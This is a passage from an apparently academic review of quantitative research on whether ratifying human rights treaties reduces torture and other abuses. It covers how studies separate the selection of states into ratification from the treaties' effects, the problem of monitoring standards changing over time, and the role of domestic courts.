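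Sorting countries by history also tends to exaggerate the treaty's effect in the middle group, unless the researcher uses only the years before each country ratified. If campaigners in a stable autocracy win free elections after ratification, the country no longer counts as a stable autocracy, but it still does if the government crushes them. The middle group therefore tends to collect the countries where mobilisation succeeded.

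Simmons's article on civil rights applies a stricter test to fair trials and religious freedom. Its models compare each country with itself over time, remove worldwide trends and try to correct for the fact that governments choose whether to ratify. With these controls, Simmons reports only weak support for the prediction that the ICCPR helps most in transitional countries.

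## Who ratifies, and how studies separate selection from effect

Suppose a treaty has no effect on the states that join it. Of 100 states, 60 have reforming governments, and each of these has a 60% chance of improving its record. Each of the other 40 has a 10% chance. Fifty of the reformers ratify, and so do ten of the others. Of these 60 ratifiers, 31 should improve (30 reformers and one other), or 52%. Of the 40 states that stay out, nine should improve, or 22.5%. Ratifiers do better by 29 percentage points only because reformers are more likely to ratify.

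The error can also go the other way. If the 40 outsiders had ratified and the 60 ratifiers had stayed out, the same useless treaty would seem to worsen conduct by 29 points. The direction of the error depends on which governments ratify, and scholars disagree about that.

### When a bad record keeps a state out

In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007), Hathaway argues that governments consider the likely consequences before ratifying. In her account, a government with a bad human rights record has a lot to lose by ratifying if courts and voters would hold it to the treaty, but little if nobody would. She tested this on more than 160 countries by estimating how each of a state's traits changes its chance of ratifying in a given year, if it has not already ratified.

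The results for the torture convention fit the argument at the democratic end of the scale. Among states with the top democracy score of 10, each extra point on a torture scale from 0 to 2 cut the chance of ratifying by about 30%. This effect weakened at lower democracy scores and disappeared between 5 and 6. With other treaties and measures of abuse, the deterrent effect often appeared at lower democracy scores. In five of the study's eleven combinations of treaty and abuse measure, a bad record significantly deterred ratification once the democracy score reached a threshold between 4 and 7.

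This kind of selection could make treaties seem to work better in more democratic states. If democracies that torture tend to stay out, the democracies that ratify tortured less to begin with. Neumayer's comparisons of each country with itself over time remove such lasting differences. But a democratic government may also stay out because it expects to use harsh methods in the next few years, and these comparisons can't correct for that.

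Hathaway's largest estimates concern new regimes. Regimes in place for ten years or less were two to four times as likely as older ones to ratify the main treaties in a given year. She had expected this of both democratic and non-democratic new regimes, because new governments have no track record with donors and investors and want to distance themselves from their predecessors. If older regimes had a 5% chance of ratifying each year, 23% of them would ratify within five years, compared with 41% to 67% of new regimes.

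Simmons's argument rests on countries in transition, where ratification and a new government are most likely to arrive together. A change of regime itself affects how the police behave, with or without a treaty.

### Opposition parties and torture

Governments with weak domestic oversight also differ in how likely they are to ratify. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the torture convention than dictatorships that don't. By CIRI's scores for 1985 to 1996, no dictatorship without torture ratified. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8%.

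Vreeland argues that opposition parties cause both the torture and the ratification. Where one party or junta holds all the power, few people dissent because they are sure the regime will punish them, so the police torture less. Where other parties are legal, nobody knows exactly how much dissent the regime will tolerate, so some activists go too far and the police torture more. The parties also press for concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one for the regime to make. Of the 122 dictatorships he observed between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified, but only five accepted both Article 21 and Article 22, a similar option for complaints from individuals.

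In Cameroon, the average torture score on Hathaway's five-point scale rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after President Paul Biya legalised other parties. In Rwanda it rose from 1.5 to 3.7, although a civil war began at about the same time and could explain much of the increase. Benin and Nepal both legalised parties in 1990. Nepal joined the Convention Against Torture in 1991 and Benin in 1992.

If Vreeland is right, the dictatorships that join the torture convention are the ones with more torture anyway, so the convention can look harmful even if it isn't. This would help explain the worse scores that Hathaway and others found after ratification. His argument also matters for partial democracies, since he counts a country as a dictatorship if its rulers face no real prospect of losing an election. His multiparty dictatorships include Mexico in the early 1990s, which other measures would place between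 dictatorship and democracy.

### Signing as a threat

In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2010), Hollyer and Rosendorff doubt this account. They ask why opposition parties would demand that a dictator join a convention that does not restrain him. When they reran Vreeland's analysis, torture stopped being a significant predictor of joining only after they included both opposition parties and his other controls, and its estimated influence hardly shrank. Torture and opposition parties occur together so often in the data that the loss of significance may only reflect imprecise estimates.

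In their own model, a dictator signs in order to frighten the opposition. He chooses an amount of torture, t, while the opposition chooses how much effort, e, to put into removing him. His chance of staying in office is t / (t + e). If holding office is worth R to him and each unit of torture costs him θ, his payoff is:

without signing: R × t / (t + e) − θt

after signing: R × t / (t + e) − kθt, where k is greater than 1

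Signing makes torture riskier for a dictator because the convention obliges its parties to try or extradite suspected torturers, which leaves him fewer safe places to flee if he falls from power. In 1998, for example, Pinochet faced extradition proceedings in Britain for torture committed under his rule in Chile.

The opposition does not know θ. A dictator with a low θ, who can torture with little harm to himself, gains the most from discouraging the opposition, so he is the one willing to accept the extra burden of signing. If k is above 1.5, and opposing the government is hard enough, only low-θ dictators sign the treaty. The opposition sees the signature, concludes that the dictator will fight hard to stay in power and makes less effort to remove him. He then needs less torture than before. If k is below 1.5, every dictator signs and the opposition learns nothing.

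The model therefore predicts that signers torture more beforehand, reduce torture afterwards and stay in office longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the last prediction on 129 authoritarian leaders between 1985 and 1996. At any given time, the risk of losing office was about half as high for leaders whose countries had signed. This comparison is biased toward finding a benefit from signing, because leaders who last longer have more years in which to sign. A second test, limited to the year after signing to avoid this bias, found an even lower risk. But it included just over 40 leaders who fell, and one of its four estimates was not statistically significant.

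Hollyer and Rosendorff say that these results are not causal. Their model also concerns signature more than ratification. When they replaced signature with ratification in the first test, the estimate was about as large but no longer statistically significant.

Simmons calls this the "Bad Boy theory of ratification". Besides her objection that governments deny torture, she argues that a ruler who wanted to look tough could execute opponents in public. She also thinks there is less to explain than the theory suggests, because average torture differed by only about 0.4 of a point on Hathaway's scale between the stable autocracies in her study that had ratified the convention and those that had not.

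Opposition groups whose members have been jailed may not believe official denials. But for the signal to work, they would also have to notice that the ruler signed the treaty and believe that signing could have consequences for the ruler. That is a lot to expect when most dictators sign the treaty without accepting its complaint procedures.

If the theory holds even in some countries, it reverses the usual selection effect there. These dictators join because they do not intend to comply, so simply comparing signers with other states would make the convention look less effective than it is.

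### Binding the next government

A new democratic government may join a demanding institution because it fears that the army or the old ruling party will return to power and undo its reforms. Membership makes it harder for its successors to reverse those reforms.

Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, tested this on 57 international organisations and 36 UN treaties between 1945 and 2000. They scored each from 0 to 10 for how much it restricts its members, giving points for features such as regular reports, consultation with NGOs and power to expel violators. The League of Arab States scored 2, CEDAW 6 and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe 8. They counted a state as democratising if it had moved up from autocracy or from the middle of the Polity scale within five years.

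Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that democratising states were no more likely than others to join an institution in a given year, but the institutions they joined imposed roughly double the restrictions of those that other states joined. The result held when they left out members of the European Union, which presses applicants to join human rights treaties.

The scores measure what an institution's rules provide for, and a committee that can meet at short notice may never do so. The data also can't show whether a government wanted to bind its successors, convince a nervous public or please established democracies that offered it something in return. In *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, Powell and Staton (2009) model courts and ratification together, and add that such motives do not explain well why so many states ratify treaties and then violate them.

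Hafner-Burton and colleagues, unlike Hathaway, found no sign that a state's record of abuse influenced what it joined. But they assumed that any such influence was the same at every level of democracy, so they could have missed an effect if a record of abuse deterred only the more democratic states from joining.

Reformers who ratify treaties to bind their successors produce the selection effect in the opening example. Their records would probably have improved without the treaty, at least while they stayed in power, so a simple comparison overstates the treaty's effect.

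### Little reward from abroad

*Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons, 2015) found almost no evidence that states received extra aid, trade, investment or praise after ratifying any of four human rights treaties. The study tested an assumption many scholars have made, that poorer states ratify because richer ones reward them for it.

Simmons gives more detail from an earlier version of this work, which covered the ICCPR and the torture convention. After ratifying, states outside the group of rich countries traded, if anything, less with that group, though the drop was statistically significant only for the ICCPR's optional protocol. German and Norwegian officials said that ratification had never been even an informal condition for aid. In 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008, the US State Department did not publicly acknowledge a single ratification. The European Union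 gave slight recognition to states that joined the torture convention.

These results show what governments received, but a government may have ratified in the hope of a reward that never came. Some rewards would also be hard to find in aid or trade figures. Hathaway notes, for example, that a state must join the European Convention on Human Rights before it can join the European Union.

Nielsen told MIT News that he thinks domestic politics matters much more, and that semi-autocratic leaders may sign to appease a budding opposition "without giving away the throne". Simmons has some evidence for this, finding that autocrats were more likely than democratic leaders to ratify near the end of their time in power, when they would not have to live with the consequences for long.

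In partial democracies, the ratifiers probably include both reformers and rulers buying time. These two groups bias a simple comparison in opposite directions, and researchers cannot assume that the biases cancel out.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The best-known argument about correcting for selection began with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 Simmons reported that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose such restrictions.

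Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that accepted Article VIII were those already prepared to keep payments free. She estimated two linked equations, one for whether a government accepts the article and one for whether it restricts payments. Some governments accept although their recorded traits make this unlikely, presumably for a reason missing from the data. If these governments also restrict payments less than expected, the correction attributes part of their good conduct to that hidden reason rather than to the treaty. After this correction, little of the treaty effect remained.

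Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may stay out because it expects the rule to bind, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. When they compared governments that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not, they again found that acceptance reduced restrictions.

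The theoretical reply seems right, but it does not establish how large the constraint is. Any estimate of its size depends on the hidden reasons for joining. In a country in transition, the hidden reason may be the revolution itself, which can change both the decision to join and the state's conduct within months. A standard bell curve describes such an event poorly. Article VIII also concerns payments that matter to other states, so neither result can be assumed to hold for torture.

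### Comparing states that look alike

Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each ratifier with a non-ratifier that has similar recorded traits. In the opening example, a researcher who knew which governments were reformers would match reformers with reformers and correctly find that the treaty had no effect.

Usually the researcher has only an imperfect indicator of which governments are reformers. Suppose that 80% of the reformers and 20% of the others have adopted a new constitution, and that she matches states on this. The false treaty effect falls from 29 points to about 21, a reduction of less than a third, even though the indicator is correct for four governments in five.

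Daniel Hill applied matching to human rights in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010). States that ratified the torture convention or the ICCPR had worse records than the states he matched them with, while those that ratified CEDAW treated women better. Reading these differences as treaty effects assumes that the traits used for matching include everything that influences both ratification and conduct. That assumption is least plausible for states in transition, because two countries may have the same Polity score, income and past record of torture while one government is releasing its political prisoners and the other is preparing for a coup.

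In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu tried to estimate governments' preferences from the treaties they joined. He treated each decision to join a treaty as a vote and placed states on a scale, as political scientists often do with legislators, so that states which had joined many of the same treaties ended up close together. He then matched ratifiers with non-ratifiers whose estimated preferences were similar. After matching, ratifying CEDAW still improved respect for women's rights, but ratifying the torture convention or the ICCPR had no significant effect.

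The harmful effects Hill found for those two treaties may therefore come from selection on traits he didn't record. That would fit Vreeland's finding that multiparty dictatorships join more and torture more. But Lupu has to assume that a state's treaty memberships show what its current government wants. States seldom leave treaties, so a new government inherits the old one's memberships, and Lupu's estimate for that state will mostly reflect what the old government wanted.

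### Looking for an accident of procedure

An instrumental variable is something that changes a state's chance of ratifying but affects its conduct only through ratification. In 2007 Hathaway was collecting data on national ratification procedures to use as an instrumental variable.

Suppose that half of the 100 states require a two-thirds vote in the legislature to ratify and half require a simple majority, and that reformers are equally common in both groups. Ratification rates are 50% in the two-thirds group and 70% in the simple-majority group. If 40% of states in each group improve, the easier rule has produced more ratifications without more improvement, so the estimated treaty effect is zero. If instead 44% of the simple-majority group improve, the researcher divides the 4 extra points of improvement by the 20 extra points of ratification and estimates that ratifying raises a state's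 chance of improving by 20 percentage points.

The same division also magnifies errors. Suppose states with the easier rule also have slightly stronger courts, and those courts alone raise the share of states that improve by 2 percentage points. The estimate will then be 10 percentage points too high.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons predicted ratification partly from a state's legal tradition, its ratification procedure and how many of its neighbours had ratified. The table lists the signs she reports next to those from matching.

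| Study | Method | Torture convention | ICCPR | CEDAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Matching on recorded traits | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Lupu | Matching on estimated preferences | No significant effect | No significant effect | Better |
| Simmons | Instrumental variables, among other methods | Better in the middle group | Better on some measures, with weak support in transitional states | Better |

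Simmons, Hill and Lupu agree only on the effect of ratifying CEDAW, the women's rights convention. For torture and civil rights, whether the estimated effect is positive or negative depends on the method. Simmons's positive results come from a subset of states, while Hill's and Lupu's estimates are averages over all states, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

Her instruments are open to question in those same states. A country that writes a new constitution after a dictatorship may change its ratification procedure and its courts in the same document. Neighbours' ratifications are also a doubtful instrument. Hathaway found that a state was up to 2% more likely to ratify for each additional percentage point of its region that had done so, but the association was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for region. She suspects that it partly reflects a shared history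 and culture. In Eastern Europe after 1989, many neighbouring states ratified treaties and held free elections within a few years of each other. An estimate based on neighbours' ratifications would attribute some effects of the fall of communism to the treaties.

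## Whether the measures of abuse can be trusted

Researchers use matching and instrumental variables to try to correct for differences between governments that ratify and those that don't, but neither method corrects errors in the abuse scores. Coders work mostly from the yearly reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International, so they can grade only the abuse that somebody discovered and wrote down. If the report writers discover a larger share of the abuse each year, a country's conduct can improve while its score stays the same or gets worse.

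Suppose a government ratifies the torture convention as it begins to let newspapers publish freely and lawyers visit prisons. The police torture fewer people than before, but outsiders hear about a larger share of the cases.

| | Before opening | After opening |
|---|---|---|
| True cases a year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share discovered | 20% | 40% |
| Reported cases | 200 | 320 |

Torture has fallen by a fifth, but reported torture has risen by 60%. Even if greater openness had raised the share of cases reported only to 25%, the 800 cases would have produced 200 reports, the same number as before, and the improvement would still have been hidden. A researcher who compared this country with a neighbour that stayed closed would probably conclude that the treaty had done harm.

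### Why the reports became stricter

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors have come to expect more of states worldwide. He calls these expectations the "standard of accountability" and thinks it has risen because monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse.

Amnesty began by working for political prisoners. State agents in Guatemala often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty did not document this until 1976 because disappearances were not yet part of its work. The number of local organisations that could supply evidence then grew, especially after the Cold War. Legal definitions also widened. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

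The State Department's reports on Guatemala show how hard it can be for coders to tell whether torture has increased or is only being reported at greater length. The section on torture had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's coders graded torture as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001, although a long civil war had ended in 1996. Torture may have increased between 1991 and 2001, but the coders also had more than six times as much text about it.

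Baekkwan Park, Kevin Greene and Michael Colaresi found a similar change when they used software to analyse the language of reports by the State Department, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. According to Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?*, the reports divided rights into more and finer categories as information increased. A new paragraph on working conditions, for example, may mean only that someone has started collecting information about them.

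Neither the State Department nor Amnesty revises old reports. If a truth commission later uncovers hundreds of killings from 1981, the 1981 report and the score based on it stay the same.

### A scale with moving thresholds

Fariss's solution is a latent-variable model, which estimates something nobody can observe directly from several imperfect indicators of it. Here the unobserved quantity is how far a government respects people's physical safety. Each source turns this into a grade by means of thresholds, much as a teacher turns exam marks into letters. For a scale on which low scores are bad, such as CIRI's, the model comes down to this:

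P(score of k or lower) = F(αₜⱼₖ − βⱼ × θᵢₜ)

- θᵢₜ is the level of respect in country i in year t, with higher values better.
- βⱼ is how closely source j follows that level.
- αₜⱼₖ is source j's threshold for score k in year t.
- F is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

CIRI's worst torture score is 0. If β is 1 and the threshold is -1, a country whose respect is 0 has an F(-1), or 27%, chance of receiving that score. If the threshold rises to 0 while the country's conduct stays the same, the chance rises to 50%. If the country's respect also rises to 1, the chance is 27% again, so the scores do not show a real improvement.

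Older measures treat the thresholds as constant. Fariss lets the thresholds for eight scores based on the yearly reports shift from year to year. He has to keep some thresholds fixed, because the formula contains only the gap between the threshold and the level of respect. He does this for five historical records of genocide, mass repression, massacres by governments and political executions. Their compilers add to old entries when new evidence appears, and killing on that scale is harder to hide than torture.

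With constant thresholds, average respect for human rights has hardly changed in decades. With moving thresholds, it worsens until the late 1970s and then improves up to 2010, when the data end. Six of the eight report-based scores became stricter. The exceptions were a torture dataset covering only 1995 to 2005 and CIRI's score for political imprisonment, an abuse Amnesty had watched closely from the start. Fariss's explanation would predict the result for political imprisonment, and the model did not force it.

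The model with moving thresholds also fits the data much better. It scores 53,706 against 55,027 on a measure where lower is better and a gap of 10 already counts as substantial. This is good evidence that the report-based scores and the records of mass killing have diverged over time. Stricter monitoring would cause this, but so would governments massacring fewer people while torturing as many as before.

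### What happens to the treaty result

Fariss then ran the same regression on both sets of estimates, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's level of respect for human rights. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with less respect when the thresholds were held constant, as Hathaway and others had found, but with more respect when the thresholds were allowed to move.

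The two coefficients clearly differ (p < 0.004). The positive coefficient is less certain, because its p-value is just under 0.10 and most researchers require 0.05. The evidence that measurement matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that parties to the convention behave better. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) extended the work to other UN treaties and reported a positive association that persists across various measures and models.

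The estimated effect of a treaty can change sign because treaties gain members over time. Suppose 20 of 100 states belong to a treaty in 1990 and 80 belong in 2010. No government changes its conduct, but stricter monitors lower every state's score from 5 to 4. Across both years, members' scores then average 4.2 (20 at 5 and 80 at 4), and non-members' scores average 4.8. The treaty appears to do harm only because most of the members' scores come from the stricter year.

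Correcting the scores does not remove this problem. If conduct improved everywhere for a reason unrelated to the treaty, such as the end of the Cold War, and the corrected scores rose from 5 to 6, members would average 5.8 and non-members 5.2. The same treaty would now appear to help, even though it had no effect.

Fariss's controls for democracy and for respect for human rights in the previous year should account for part of such a trend, though perhaps not all of it. He says these regressions are not designed to show causation. Governments that respect human rights may be more likely to ratify, the treaty may improve conduct, or both may be true.

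A model that gives each year its own baseline roughly corrects for both versions of the problem, because it compares members with non-members in the same year. Neumayer had already observed that the harmful effect seemed to lose significance in such a model. He and Fariss reached similar conclusions by different methods, and their combined findings make it hard to believe that the torture convention causes torture. Finding out whether it prevents torture still requires dealing with the selection problem, which a better measure of torture does not solve.

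Fariss also thinks scholars should re-examine theories built on the old negative result, including Vreeland's and Hollyer and Rosendorff's accounts of why states that torture join. This is reasonable, but much of the evidence for those accounts covers only the mid-1980s to 1996, so a gradual change in standards had less time to distort it.

### Can massacres calibrate torture?

David Cingranelli, who helped create CIRI, and Mikhail Filippov challenged the improving trend in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They argued that Fariss's assumptions gave great weight to rare mass killings and little to more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. To show this, they replaced all the data on the more common abuses with random numbers and reran the model, and the trend still improved in the same way. When they changed the assumptions so that all the indicators could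 have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

Fariss replied that his critics had offered little evidence that standards were constant or that human rights had failed to improve. He also thought they had misunderstood his argument by focusing on how academics code the reports. He argues that the standard changes earlier, when monitors gather information and write the reports. He maintains that mass killing and torture belong to the same underlying process of repression, in which a leader who feels threatened chooses among several tools. On average, he argues, governments that use one of these tools more also use the others more.

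That average may hide the cases that matter here, in which a government replaces one kind of abuse with another. Fariss's original article cites research by Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt in which leaders sometimes replaced killing with political imprisonment, or the reverse. It also mentions the Philippines, where the authorities began to make opponents disappear to avoid scrutiny of other abuses. If a government stops massacring villagers and starts torturing suspects in police stations, a model that puts all abuses on one scale may record an improvement. Fariss found the same trend in versions of the model that allow different abuses to be related in other ways. But the random-number test suggests that the trend comes mainly from the killing records, which contain no direct information about torture.

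Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, looked for where bias enters. They trained software on several years of reports and the scores coders had given them, then had it predict scores for later years. If the same kind of text had always received the same score, the predictions should not have drifted from the coders' scores. They found substantial evidence of bias over time and, according to their appendix, the results were consistent whether they trained the software on three, five, seven or ten years at a time. They also ran an experiment on the coders and found no sign that the coders were responsible, so they attributed the bias to monitoring and reporting.

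This supports Fariss on where the problem lies. It doesn't show that he was right to use mass killings as the fixed point, and the size of the improvement depends on that choice. For the torture convention, the safest reading is that the uncorrected scores make recent decades look worse than they were, by an unknown amount.

### Countries that open faster than the rest

Fariss's correction uses thresholds that vary by source and by year but are the same for every country. Even a perfect version would therefore remove a worldwide rise in strictness but not the extra scrutiny a country receives when its press has just opened, which is an important omission for partial democracies.

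In the example at the start of this section, the share of torture cases discovered rose from 20% to 40%. Suppose the worldwide average rose only from 20% to 25%. Correcting for the average means dividing the 320 reported cases by 1.25, which gives 256. Torture still seems to have risen by 28%, although it fell by 20%. Giving each year its own baseline would not help, because that also removes only what all countries have in common.

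When a government closes the press, reported abuse can fall even as actual abuse rises. For example, if actual cases rise from 800 to 1,000 while the share discovered falls from 40% to 20%, reported cases drop from 320 to 200.

Changes in reporting distort the scores less for stable democracies and stable autocracies when a study compares each country with itself over time, because their openness changes slowly. The distortion is greatest for states in transition, where Simmons expects ratification to do the most good. If these states tend to ratify just as they open up, scores based on reports will understate the treaty's benefit or make it look like harm. If a country ratifies and later becomes more autocratic, a fall in reporting may look like a fall in torture caused by the treaty.

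Some results discussed earlier therefore look less solid. Cameroon's score on Hathaway's torture scale rose after the president legalised opposition parties, and Vreeland takes this as a sign that such parties lead to more torture. They may well do so, but an opposition party also gives foreign diplomats somebody to ask about torture, and Hathaway's scale relies on what those diplomats' government published. A one-party state with few reported cases may just be good at hiding torture.

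None of these studies measures how large the distortion is in partial democracies. The distortion largely does not affect outcomes that can be measured without exposing a secret, such as executions under published sentences or girls' school enrolment, although governments can falsify school figures too.

### Shorter reports from Washington

Until recently, the main worry was that monitors had become stricter. The State Department's reports for 2024, published in August 2025, raise the worry that they are becoming more lenient. The reports are much shorter than earlier editions. The department wrote that there were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses in El Salvador, though a year earlier it had listed credible reports of unlawful killings, torture and life-threatening prison conditions. A coder who follows the text faithfully would have to record a large improvement, even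 though the country's president had taken control of the constitutional court.

Fariss's thresholds can move down as well as up, so his method could in principle correct for a general loosening of standards. But all countries share the same threshold in a given year, so the method could not correct for leniency towards some governments and severity towards others.

The datasets differ in how exposed they are to flaws in the State Department's reports. The Political Terror Scale grades those reports and Amnesty's separately, so researchers can drop the State Department grades or compare the two sets to see where they have begun to diverge. CIRI combines both sources in a single score and gives precedence to Amnesty's information. This protects the score where Amnesty has covered an abuse, but where it has not, an omission by the State Department can look the same as good conduct.

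## Studies of courts, legislatures and leaders

Most cross-country comparisons used a single score for all domestic constraints on a government. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, note that Hathaway and Neumayer both used Polity to measure legal constraints, although it also reflects how far voters can choose their rulers. Voters who feel threatened may tolerate torture, and a suspect then depends on judges for protection. Some researchers have therefore studied courts, legislatures and the leader's position separately.

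### A torture claim from the cell to the judgment

Suppose the police in a country that has ratified the torture convention beat a man until he confesses. A court can enforce the treaty against the government only if he brings a claim, a judge agrees to hear it, he proves what happened, the judge rules for him and officials obey the ruling. A weak court can stop this process at any point, even before he has spoken to a lawyer.

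In Powell and Staton's model, the victim weighs the cost of suing against what he could expect to recover. He sues only if

q > δ / (β × k)

- q is the chance that the courts are effective.
- δ is what it costs him to sue.
- k is the value of what he lost.
- β is the share of it that a court could restore.

A torture victim who lost something worth 0.5 could recover 80% of it, or 0.4, from an effective court. If the burden of suing is 0.1, he sues only if he thinks the chance that the court is effective is above 25%. If suing might also get him arrested again, the burden could be 0.3, and he would need a chance above 75%. A country with useless courts may therefore have hardly any torture cases, because victims see no point in bringing them.

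A judge who does go ahead may find that nobody can rely on the treaty in a domestic court, or that an amnesty protects the officers. Somebody also has to start a criminal case. *Ratification and Human Rights Prosecutions* (Dancy and Sikkink, 2012) points out that some countries let victims, or organisations representing them, open a criminal case or join the public prosecutor's. Treaties apply directly in both Argentina and Uruguay, but only Argentina allows this. Where only a public prosecutor can bring charges, a government that controls the prosecutors can stop the case before it reaches a judge.

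*Best Evidence* (2013), by Yonatan Lupu, argues that the biggest difference between rights in court is how hard a violation is to prove. When police beat someone in a cell, the only witnesses besides the victim are usually the officers who did it. The bruises fade, and a criminal court demands a high standard of proof. If the victim dies, the court loses its best witness. An editor whose newspaper the government has closed, by contrast, can bring the closure order to court. The ICCPR covers both kinds of abuse, so Lupu could compare them under one treaty. He found that where courts were independent, ratification improved respect for freedoms such as speech and religion, but he found no such improvement for physical abuse.

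This result weakens the case that the torture convention works through lawsuits. It gives more reason to expect lawsuits to work against censorship, banned meetings and unfair election rules, which leave a public record. A partial democracy with reasonably good judges might improve in these areas after ratifying while its police continue to torture, and a study that measures only torture would miss the improvement.

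Even a victim with good evidence needs a judge who is willing to rule against the government and a government that will obey. Powell and Staton call a court effective only if both conditions hold. They also warn that judges often avoid cases in which the government might defy them. A court that avoids every such case can look independent, and the government will appear to obey all its rulings. In El Salvador both conditions have failed. President Bukele first defied the Supreme Court, and his allies later replaced its constitutional judges.

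### Ratify and torture, or stay out

Governments can foresee all this before they ratify. Powell and Staton asked why so many ratify and torture anyway. In an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83% of the states that had ratified the torture convention without reservation had at least one reported case of torture, and 42% had at least 50. The figures for democracies were 77% and 30%. Of all these ratifiers, 81% had a reported case in the year they joined.

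These figures measure compliance, so they don't show whether the treaty changed anything. One reported case is enough to count as a violation, a hard standard for a country with thousands of police officers to meet. Across all countries and years in Powell and Staton's data, including those without ratification, the shares are 83% and 43%, almost the same as the figures above.

In a model meant to explain the pattern, a government can torture an opponent before he challenges it. Torture has some downside for the government, and so does staying out of the treaty, because other states and NGOs then treat the government as a pariah. If the government ratifies and the victim sues, it suffers the same stigma, and an effective court also punishes it.

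The following table applies the model to invented numbers. The government starts with 1, an opponent it leaves alone will take 0.6 of that, and torturing him uses up 0.2. The victim sues only if he thinks the chance of an effective court is above 25%, as in the example above.

| Government's choice | 20% chance of an effective court, stigma 0.1 | 30% chance, stigma 0.1 | 30% chance, stigma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
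| Ratify and torture | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Stay out and torture | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ratify and not torture | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In Powell and Staton's model, when the chance of an effective court is 20%, nobody sues, and the government does best by ratifying a treaty against torture and torturing anyway. They see this pattern in Albania, Brazil, Nigeria and Peru. When the chance rises to 30%, victims start to sue, and the government prefers not to ratify and continues to torture. Their example is the United States, which ratified only with reservations that tied the meaning of torture to its own constitution. The government ratifies and stops torturing only when the stigma is also heavy.

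The treaty prevents torture only in that last column. Without the treaty, there would be no stigma for staying out, and the government would torture because torturing would be worth 0.8 to it and holding back only 0.4. In this model, then, better courts prevent torture only if the government also cares a good deal about its standing abroad. Nielsen and Simmons found that states gained almost nothing from abroad by ratifying. States might still punish those that stay out, but the finding gives little reason to assume that the stigma is large.

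Powell and Staton tested the model on data for 1987 to 2000, estimating ratification and torture together. Judges can hide their weakness by avoiding conflict, so Powell and Staton looked for a sign of effective courts that does not depend on rulings. One of their measures is the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than cash, because people are more willing to leave money in a bank if they trust the courts to enforce contracts. They also used experts' ratings of law and order and three codings of judicial independence based on State Department reports.

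The next table gives the estimated chance that a state has ratified in full and also tortures, for weak and strong courts, with its other traits held at their averages.

| Measure of courts | Any torture: weak courts | Any torture: strong courts | 50 or more cases: weak courts | 50 or more cases: strong courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money not held as cash | 88% | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| Law and order rating | 88% | 72% | 68% | 49% |
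| Cingranelli and Richards | 66% | 60% | 29% | 21% |
| Tate and Keith | 62% | 62% | 34% | 29% |
| Howard and Carey | 53% | 57% | 24% | 22% |

The chance that a country both ratifies and tortures falls in most rows, and Powell and Staton count seven of the ten differences as statistically significant. The size of the fall is very uncertain. For the cash measure and any torture, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 59 percentage points. The comparisons in the first two rows are also between countries near opposite ends of the scale, so a modest court reform would achieve much less.

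The model also predicts that states with strong courts will more often stay out of the treaty while practicing torture. Powell and Staton found little support for this, with a significant increase in only one of ten tests. The results for torture itself are much firmer. Stronger courts were associated with less torture on nearly every measure, even after controlling for whether the country held competitive elections. Elections were also linked to less systematic torture in most of the statistical models, but court strength more consistently predicted whether a state tortured at all.

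The study doesn't show that courts are enforcing the treaty, because a good judge can punish a violent police officer under domestic assault laws, which every country has. To show that ratification adds something, a researcher would have to compare how torture changes after ratification in countries with strong courts and in countries with weak ones. Lupu made roughly that comparison for the ICCPR and found no effect on physical abuse. The two studies are compatible if effective courts restrain torture with or without a treaty.

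The cash measure reflects whether courts protect property, so it can miss governments that leave commercial judges alone but pressure those who hear political cases. This weakness matters for partial democracies. Powell and Staton name Chile and Singapore as the states most associated with this pattern, and their results held when they excluded both.

Courtenay Conrad, in *Divergent Incentives for Dictators* (2014), applies similar reasoning to dictatorships. Vreeland had treated joining the torture convention as an easy concession to opposition parties. Conrad argues that the concession is harder to make when courts are effective, because the opposition can then ask a judge to enforce the dictator's promise. Effective courts therefore discourage a dictator from joining even when opposition parties give him a reason to. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959 and the courts are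 capable, stayed out of both the torture convention and the ICCPR for decades. Singapore is only one case, but it helps to explain why researchers find few dictatorships with strong courts among the convention's members and can say little about how the convention would work in them.

### Putting officials on trial

Most human rights treaties hold the state as a whole responsible. In 1988, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found Honduras responsible for disappearances and ordered it to compensate the families, but no official went to prison. Dancy and Sikkink asked whether treaties that call for prosecuting individuals, such as the torture convention, lead to more trials of officials.

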